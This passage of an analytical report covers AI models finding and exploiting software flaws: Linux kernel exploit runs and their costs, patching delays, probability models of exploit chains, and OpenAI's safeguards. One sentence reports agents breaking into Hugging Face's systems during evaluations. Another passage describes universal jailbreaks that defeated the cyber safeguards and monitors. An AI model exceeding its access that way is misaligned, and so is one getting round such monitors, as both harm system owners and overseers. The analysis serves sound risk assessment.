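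The run used $1,213,430 in credits for OpenAI's API, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. This includes the cost of searching code where the agents found nothing, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. An attacker who needs only one exploit might have to spend more than $1,280 to get it, because that figure is an average from a large search with many successes. OpenAI regards the figure as an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper.

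OpenAI had run similar projects earlier in the year. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives July results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* mentions an earlier effort with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The last row shows a separate run against an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploits of a hardened Linux kernel.

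| Run | Privilege-escalation exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, reported in June | 24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| Unreleased model, October | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |
| Unreleased model, hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | about $1,570 |

The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits as the July run but cost 2.4 times as much. At July's cost per exploit, the October budget would have paid for about 390 exploits. The rest of the increase came from producing more exploits per dollar, through a better model, a better pipeline or both. This improvement came even though maintainers had spent the three months between the runs fixing and strengthening the code, which should have left fewer easy flaws.

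Sol's 166 exploits show that it could do more than build exploit primitives when the target was a kernel and the attacker already had an account. It produced many working root exploits for Linux in the same month that OpenAI reported it had built no full chain alone in VulnLMP. The two results are compatible because a privilege escalation is only one link of a chain, and the Linux pipeline divided the work into stages that people had designed. OpenAI also has not said whether Linux was among VulnLMP's targets.

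Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this type. OpenAI multiplied these prizes by 948 to get a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million. No contest would pay the full prize hundreds of times, and such a large supply would drive the price down. The kernelCTF comparison is more realistic. That programme had accepted 26 zero-day privilege-escalation exploits in 2026, and OpenAI's pipeline built 21 in 112 hours. OpenAI estimates that those 21 would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them all.

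TechRadar thought the report read partly like marketing for the new model. OpenAI does have an interest in impressive numbers, and it has kept the exploitation techniques secret. Outsiders can use the patches and public discussions to check some of the flaws, but not whether the exploits worked as described.

#### How fast maintainers patched

When the scan and the human analysis ended after ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more. If these groups do not overlap, 545 flaws, or 57%, had no publicly known fix or report.

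These numbers are a poor measure of how fast maintainers respond to AI-generated reports because, according to Infobae, the maintainers made this progress on their own while OpenAI's analysis was still under way. They are mainly evidence that other people were finding the same flaws at the same time. OpenAI has since sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, but it is not known how long maintainers take to fix the flaws after receiving them. A fix in the main kernel must also reach each version of Linux and then users' machines. OpenAI advises people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account can get full control of a system that lacks the latest patches.

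Response times differ greatly between projects. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched a programme to help open-source maintainers find and fix vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, fixed a group of reported issues almost immediately. Other projects may not be able to respond as quickly. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports to handle in the same limited time.

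### Different models, different flaws

To study how much work AI vulnerability reports create for maintainers, the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same harness (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models produced 446 reports. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct issues. A maintainer who received all the reports would have had to read almost four for each real issue.

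The models also exaggerated severity. They rated 45% of the issues High or Critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. In one case, GLM-5.3 rated an issue Critical, Mythos rated it High, and Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. After testing, Echo rated it Low. The searches cost about $22 for GLM-5.3, $30 for Sol and $303 for Mythos. A few days of an expert's time to check the reports could easily cost more than all three searches combined.

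Only one of the 121 issues turned up in all three models' results. Two models found 20 of them, and a single model found the other 100. The pattern allows a rough estimate of how much all three missed. Suppose the projects contain N issues, and each model finds any given issue with probability p, independently of the others. The expected numbers of issues found by exactly one and exactly two models are

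3Np(1 − p)² and 3Np²(1 − p).

Dividing the second by the first gives p/(1 − p), which is 20/100 in Echo's results. This makes p one in six and N about 290, so the three models together would have missed around 170 issues. The same assumptions predict one or two issues found by all three models, and Echo observed one. In reality, some issues are harder to find than others, so this method usually underestimates the number missed.

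A defender who searches with one model can therefore easily miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. The chance that someone else finds the same flaw grows with the number of people searching. Under the same assumptions, three other searchers would together find 42% of the issues that a first searcher had found. Many groups examine the Linux kernel, which helps to explain why others already knew of about 43% of the flaws OpenAI found in it. A small library may have only one group examining it.

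Echo has a commercial interest in these conclusions. Its co-founder used the study to argue that companies need to validate findings and deliver fixes continuously across thousands of components, which is work that security companies sell. Echo has not named the three projects, because the maintainers are still dealing with the flaws. The low overlap may also be partly due to chance, since a single model can find different flaws each time it runs. Running each model several times would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

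### Few published flaws lead to known attacks

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and their use in attacks, traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). It found confirmed exploitation of 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for vulnerabilities in general.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings. These had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. That is an attack rate of 0.8% among published entries, but with so few entries the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 4%. Some of the other 22,900 or so findings were probably duplicates or minor bugs, but others may have been unpublished because they were waiting for a fix, since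 finders normally keep a flaw secret until the maintainers have had time to repair it.

The rate is low partly because attacks can come long after disclosure, so a count made in the summer of 2026 could not be final. VulnCheck found that among flaws that attackers exploit, the first confirmed attack came on or before the day of disclosure for about 23%, and within 80 days for half. Suppose the AI-found flaws became public evenly from January to June, VulnCheck stopped counting at the end of June, and new attacks followed disclosure at a steady rate. Only about half of the eventual attacks would then have been visible, and the share of exploited flaws would eventually rise from 1.3% to about 2.6%, which is still low.

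The median time to a first attack on an exploited flaw is also falling. A year earlier, it was 120 days. Faster exploit development with AI could explain this, but so could better detection or a change in the kinds of software attackers target.

Under-detection lowers the count further, because an attack is confirmed only after someone notices it, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it. A careful intruder who breaks into a few organisations may escape notice for months, and a victim who does notice may keep quiet. Attacks on websites, which made up a third of VulnCheck's cases, are probably detected more often than a spy's use of a single phone exploit.

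The count also leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. VulnCheck can trace a flaw to AI only if the finder discloses how they found it, and most people who do so are researchers trying to get the flaw fixed. Suppose attackers used AI to find 50 zero-days and exploited 20 of them. If defenders later discovered five of those attacks, they would have no way of knowing that a model had found the flaws, so all 50 would be missing from the AI-assisted total. The 1.3% figure therefore describes flaws that defenders found and published, and is almost no evidence of how often attackers use the flaws they find themselves.

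Disclosure also usually leads to a fix, so some of the 1,061 flaws may have escaped exploitation because users installed updates in time. To the extent that this happened, the low exploitation rate reflects successful defense.

Even if attackers exploit a constant share of disclosed flaws, attacks can increase as more flaws are disclosed. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat intelligence group cited by ENTER.CO. If attackers exploited 1.3% of them, the number of exploited flaws would rise from about 66 a month to about 140. But the share may fall, because attackers have limited time and may not need so many different flaws.

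Research on criminals' conversations found little sign of AI-driven hacking, at least until early 2026. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a study of 97,895 threads on underground forums since the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers classified 97.3% of them as unrelated to the criminal use of AI. Low-skilled users mostly kept using ready-made scripts, which worked well enough. But the study came out in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the most capable attackers are unlikely to discuss their methods on such forums.

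Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations.

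## What finding bugs without a full exploit implies for misuse

A model that finds real bugs and builds exploit primitives, but never completes an exploit chain, has done part of an attacker's work. How much that helps depends on who the attacker is and what they can add.

### Why one weak step limits the harm

OpenAI wrote in the July system card for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If an attacker has to complete every step, a single difficult one limits the whole attack.

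Suppose a model has found a suspicious crash in a browser. It has a 90% chance of reproducing the crash, a 50% chance of then building a primitive, a 20% chance of turning the primitive into code execution in the renderer, and a 10% chance of escaping the sandbox from there. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked. The chance of a full chain from this lead is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

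Reproducing every crash would raise the model's overall success rate to only 1%. Even if the first three steps always worked, the sandbox would limit that rate to 10%. Better bug-finding therefore adds little as long as the model is bad at finishing exploits.

Attacks that rarely succeed can still do a lot of harm if many people try them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each made ten attempts a year, each with a 0.9% chance of success, about nine attacks would succeed.

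Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of them, and none of the four factors was the main cause in all of them. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and the other estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. The method also counts each step as a complete success or a complete failure, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. If a step required a working exploit, Sol would get no credit for a primitive.

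A step can also be a bottleneck because it is expensive. A step that usually fails is a weak barrier if another attempt costs a few dollars. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes looking for bottlenecks in the security company Mandiant's data on real attacks and in experts' estimates of what each phase costs.

### An expert, or 300 leads

The 0.9% applies to a model that works alone on one lead. Suppose an expert takes over at the sandbox and has an 80% chance of escaping it. The chance of a full chain rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 7.2%, eight times as high. The model's ability has not changed, so a test of the model alone would still show 0.9%.

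The attacker could instead keep the model working alone and give it more leads. With 300 independent leads, the chance of at least one full chain is

1 − (1 − 0.009)^300 ≈ 93%.

An attacker with both the expert and the model would need only about 36 leads for the same chance. A well-funded group could plausibly find hundreds of leads, since OpenAI's agents reported 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel in 12 hours.

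It also matters whether a failure destroys earlier progress. Suppose each retry of a step has the same chance of success as the first attempt. An attacker who keeps each completed step and repeats only the one that failed would need an average of about 18 single-step attempts to finish the chain, while one who had to start again after every failure would need about 271.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how this difference affects safety tests. They used published results in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages of a task unrelated to hacking. From these, they calculated how many attempts at single stages a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the beginning,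 but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

Exploit development on a private copy of a browser is closer to the second case. The attacker still has the primitive after a failed sandbox escape and can try again. Against a live server, a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner, which can mean starting over. An evaluation that restarts the model from scratch on each attempt may therefore underestimate a patient attacker.

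The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assumes that there is only one route to the goal and that each stage is at least as hard in practice as in the test. Neither assumption is certain to hold in vulnerability research. On ExploitGym, for example, models often found another route by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were assigned.

### When attempts fail for the same reason

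The 93% figure assumes that the 300 leads are independent. Suppose instead that the 10% is the chance that the model can find any way out of this browser's sandbox. Then the leads all succeed or all fail at that step, because the same escape works for every one of them.

Each lead still has a 9% chance of reaching the sandbox, so with 300 leads the model will almost certainly get there. But the campaign as a whole succeeds only 10% of the time, and another 3,000 leads would not raise that rate.

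Sol's failures may have been partly of this type. OpenAI blamed Sol's results in VulnLMP mainly on poor judgement in exploit development, which would affect many leads at once. But that weakness would probably not ruin every lead equally, so a large campaign's true chance of success would lie between the two extremes.

An expert helps much more when the leads share a bottleneck. With independent leads, scale alone already raises the chance of success to 93%, so an expert can add at most seven percentage points. With a shared bottleneck, an expert with an 80% chance of escaping the sandbox raises the campaign's chance from 10% to 80%. If somebody published a working escape, everyone using the model against that browser would benefit.

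A shared cause can also make a chain more likely to succeed than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. Suppose evaluators tested the four steps separately, starting each test from a prepared position, and got the same four percentages. If one underlying skill decided every step, the runs good enough to escape the sandbox would also be good enough for the earlier steps, and the full chain would succeed 10% of the time instead of 0.9%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple version in which a hidden condition decides every attempt in a campaign. A two-step task then has the same chance of success as a single step, so multiplying the two steps' chances gives too low an answer.

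### What a small number of failures leaves open

Evaluators have to infer Sol's true probabilities from its record. Its nine failures on the hardest FrontierCyber challenges in July are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 28% (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The 28% figure is an upper limit on Sol's success rate, not an estimate of it. Someone who considered every rate equally likely before the test would afterwards expect Sol to succeed on about 9% of such challenges. But people making decisions about a dangerous capability have to take the upper limit seriously. At a 28% success rate, an attacker who made five similar attempts would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

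Evaluators would need 299 failures without a single success to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate below 1%. Attackers could still succeed in the same number of attempts. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, another 299 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A company can hardly test a model as many times as its millions of users will use it.

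Evaluators can learn more from why the runs failed than from how many failed. A success rate near 28% would be hard to believe if all nine runs stopped far from the goal, but easier to believe if several ended one step short. For example, OpenAI found that Sol had enough leads but chose badly among them, which suggests that an experienced person could supply the missing skill.

### Who gains from an unfinished exploit

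A novice needs a finished exploit because they lack the skill to use a primitive, which requires deciding what to overwrite and how to get from there to running code. In the example, the novice adds nothing to the model's 0.9%. The July result is therefore most reassuring about inexperienced people who want to attack a fully updated browser.

Many novices would choose easier targets. In the July card, OpenAI described the cyber skills of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as broad but shallow, and potentially usable at scale against software that is not hardened. OpenAI designed its safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking many poorly protected systems. Such attackers don't care which systems they compromise and don't need a full browser exploit chain. Commenting on a later test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that many real networks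 may be less secure than the simulated one.

A model that finds flaws and builds primitives but can't finish an exploit still saves a skilled team time. Suppose a team needs ten weeks for an exploit chain: three to find the flaws, three to build primitives and four to finish and test the exploit. If a model reduces the first two stages from six weeks to one, the team needs five weeks per chain and can build about ten a year instead of five. Even if the model did those stages instantly, the team would still need the last four weeks, so it could work at most two and a half times as fast as it did without the model.

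In Project Zero's Pixel 9 case, most of the work came after the researchers had found the flaws. A model that only found bugs would have saved the team relatively little time, while one that also produced reliable primitives could have saved weeks. Sol produced some primitives, but OpenAI has not published how long a person would have needed to build them.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly skilled, well-funded groups may get less immediate value from AI tools than beginners do, but can cause great harm. For example, a team that already builds five exploit chains a year may see little value in a model that supplies leads, but five more chains in its hands could do more damage than any number of failed attempts by novices.

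OpenAI built its threat model for Sol around three severe outcomes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. It judged that the likely attackers, such as mid-tier states and criminal groups, lacked skills, staff time, equipment and money, and that Sol's progress did "not necessarily" remove these obstacles. This cautious wording leaves open the possibility that Sol could remove one obstacle for a group that had already overcome the others.

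An n-day attacker can begin with the published fix. According to the security company Expel's summary of an interview with its chief technology officer, Greg Notch, a patch shows attackers exactly where to look, and exploiting the flaw it fixes now takes less skill. In the invented chain, knowing where the bug is would help only with the early steps, which were already the easiest. The attacker gains more if the victim has installed neither update, because a published flaw may then work for the hardest step too. GLM-5.3-Flash needed only two public flaws for its Chrome exploit, and Hacktron's work with Sol also started from published fixes.

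Attackers can also save bugs they can't yet exploit. Resilience's *What Project Glasswing means for your security program* reports that the internet company Cloudflare observed that models before Claude Mythos Preview would find an interesting bug, explain why it mattered and then stop without establishing whether it was exploitable. Mythos Preview could combine several such minor bugs into one serious exploit. An attacker who collected leads with Sol in July could therefore have saved them and used a stronger model later to build an exploit, unless the maintainers fixed the bugs first.

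### Does bug-finding favour defenders?

Defenders can also use a bug found without a full exploit. A maintainer can often fix it after seeing a reliable crash and understanding its cause, without knowing how to exploit it fully. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security) that finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it. He thinks this gives defenders an advantage, but that it will probably shrink as models improve.

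OpenAI judged that wide access to dual-use cyber abilities (those that serve both attack and defence) was "currently a net positive", because its tests suggested that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking hardened targets. It warned that the opportunity might narrow. The company did not publish a calculation of the benefits and harms, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

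The newsletter article *Cybersecurity after Mythos* gives another reason for optimism. Defenders who get a strong model first could remove most of the easy bugs before attackers have anything comparable. This would not help if programs contained a practically endless supply of serious flaws, since fixing one would make no difference. But Mythos Preview found one 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD rather than a thousand, which is what one would expect if each further bug is harder to find than the last.

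Later evidence on the Linux kernel is less favourable to this argument. Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws in July, and maintainers had been making repairs since then, but in October OpenAI's newer model produced exploits for 948. The supply of flaws may be finite, but a better model can find many that its predecessor missed, so a head start with one model doesn't protect software against the next.

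A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts that defenders will probably win in the end, because fixing bugs scales better than exploiting them. But it warns that fixing the code does not by itself fix the problem. Defenders, like attackers, have to succeed at every step in a chain. Suppose a model finds a given bug 90% of the time, the maintainers get to the report 80% of the time, their repair is correct 90% of the time, and 70% of users install it within a month. Then only about 45% of users are safe from that bug after a month (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7).

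The defender has a large advantage because a correct fix protects every user who installs it against anyone trying to exploit the bug, whereas each attacker has to build or buy an exploit. But the defender has to fix every exploitable bug, and an attacker may need only one that remains unfixed.

The number of bugs that stay open depends heavily on how quickly maintainers can fix them. According to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers by May 2026, and 75 of them (14%) had been fixed. A fix took about two weeks on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. If the average covers only fixed bugs, it is too low, because the slowest fixes were not yet finished. Many of the 455 open bugs may also have been reported only recently, so the 14% doesn't show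 how many will stay open for long.

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) points out the benefits are uneven. Most of the more than forty organisations with early access to Mythos Preview have enough engineers to act on what it finds. Other organisations already know of flaws they cannot repair, so finding more doesn't help them.

Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) says defenders will probably come out ahead on phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. Cars, electrical transformers, household appliances and old banking and airline systems are not easy to update, and the essay says this could mean a few years of constant hacks. The entrepreneur Steve Blank is more pessimistic and thinks Mythos gives attackers the advantage for now, according to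 Particle.news' *Analysts Weigh Anthropic’s Mythos and the New Rules of Cyber Defense*.

Optimists and pessimists disagree less than they seem to, because the optimists are mostly talking about the long run and the pessimists about the transition. They do disagree about how long the transition will last and how much harm it will do, which depends mainly on how fast people can produce and install correct fixes.

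### How well models repair what they find

If models could write the fixes as well as find the bugs, much of the delay would disappear. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for the security company 1Password in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They used six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Every correct fix required changes in several places.

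GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in total. The researchers varied the instructions and how freely the models could work. In some prompts, they deliberately included wrong information about the cause of the bug or the right way to fix it, as a real bug report might. Both models graded each patch, and people reviewed the patches they disagreed on. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

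1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the updated results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

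The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully checked information and fell to 15% with wrong information. The 31% figure is more worrying because it means better bug reports alone would not solve the problem.

More than a third of the patches that did close the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for adding AI features to Java programs, both models often wrote patches that blocked the known attack by altering certain characters in the user's input. A differently written attack might still reach the unsafe component that processed the input, which a proper repair would have replaced.

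A crash shows one way to reach a bug, which weakens the argument that a crash is enough for a fix. A model that has seen only that way may block it and leave the others open. Publishing such a patch could even help an attacker, because it would reveal where the flaw is without removing it.

Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was complete. At a 26% success rate, a maintainer who relied on such patches would have to examine almost four to find each clean one, and could not identify it by price or appearance. In response to 1Password, Anthropic said that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running the software as well as reading the code, and leaving the final review to experts.

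The 26% comes from six difficult bugs that the researchers picked, so it is not a general success rate for AI patches. Results differed a lot between the bugs, so even thousands of attempts are evidence about only six cases. Many prompts contained errors, and the average would have been higher with fewer misleading prompts. 1Password has acknowledged criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back.

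An older model scored higher on another test. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of 63 vulnerabilities (52%), and reports steady progress since then. The two tests used different bugs and rules, so they don't show that the older model was better. Together they suggest that models can already repair many ordinary flaws but are unreliable on complicated ones, which are common in hardened software.

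### What OpenAI did with the partial result

OpenAI treated Sol as High and released it broadly with safeguards intended for that level. According to the July card, these safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those used for earlier models. One new component monitored the model's internal activity as it wrote and could pause the answer for a closer check. Another system scanned whole conversations, and OpenAI could restrict or ban accounts that showed a pattern of misuse.

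OpenAI's rules for Sol followed the division between finding bugs and exploiting them. Ordinary users could ask for help looking for flaws in code, debugging programs or learning about security. OpenAI blocked users from doing large-scale automated vulnerability research or developing exploit chains unless they belonged to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies the identity of security professionals. If the safeguards worked, an attacker could get help with a single lead, but not with 300 leads or with joining exploits together.

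OpenAI was less worried about a trick that defeats the safeguards once, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. If the misses were independent, an attack that needed three such exchanges would go unnoticed 0.7% of the time.

But these misses can also have a shared cause. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that repeatedly defeats the safeguards, so an attacker who has one doesn't have to get lucky in every exchange. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some of them allowed long automated work on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The jailbreaks didn't appear to reduce the models' skill. AISI's testers had more information about the safeguards than real attackers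 would. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

On 10 August, OpenAI expanded access for defenders in two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users Sol without the outer safeguards that normally screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also refuses far fewer requests. Applicants must pass identity checks, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about their work. From 1 September, individual members also needed a physical security key to log in.

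Security professionals gain the most from an unfinished exploit because they can supply the missing steps, and OpenAI also places the fewest restrictions on them. The model's inability to finish an exploit chain offers little protection against attackers with the same skills, so the company relies on its vetting to tell them apart from defenders.

### How long the July verdict lasted

OpenAI published its rating of Sol as "High but not Critical" on 9 July 2026. It announced 29 days later that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, and it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. "High but not Critical" therefore described OpenAI's strongest publicly assessed model for 54 days.

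That leaves defenders very little time. The first phone maker to fix the Pixel 9 decoder flaw took 139 days from Project Zero's report. At that speed, a company that received a similar report on the day the July card came out would have shipped its update in late November.

Attackers did not all gain Astra's abilities on 1 September, because OpenAI limited access to its advanced cyber functions and trained it to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But a developer can control only its own models. Resilience cites Anthropic's estimate that well-funded attackers would have abilities like those of Mythos Preview through open-weight models within 6 to 18 months. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly strong at building complete exploits, appeared about four months later.

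OpenAI's verdict on Sol was that it did not build a full chain by itself in one set of tests. Astra, a different model, built one by itself less than two months later, but that is not evidence that Sol could have. A full chain that Sol built alone against a hardened target in its standard configuration would be evidence against the verdict. The closest published results are Sol's root exploits for Linux, which require an account on the machine, and Hacktron's Chrome exploit, for which ThreatCluster mentions no sandbox escape.

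The July verdict on Sol may have been entirely correct, but Astra is evidence against using it as a forecast. OpenAI's case for broad access depended on models being worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and that gap had narrowed considerably by September. Anyone who had planned in July for several years of weak exploit development would have been wrong about OpenAI's next flagship model.
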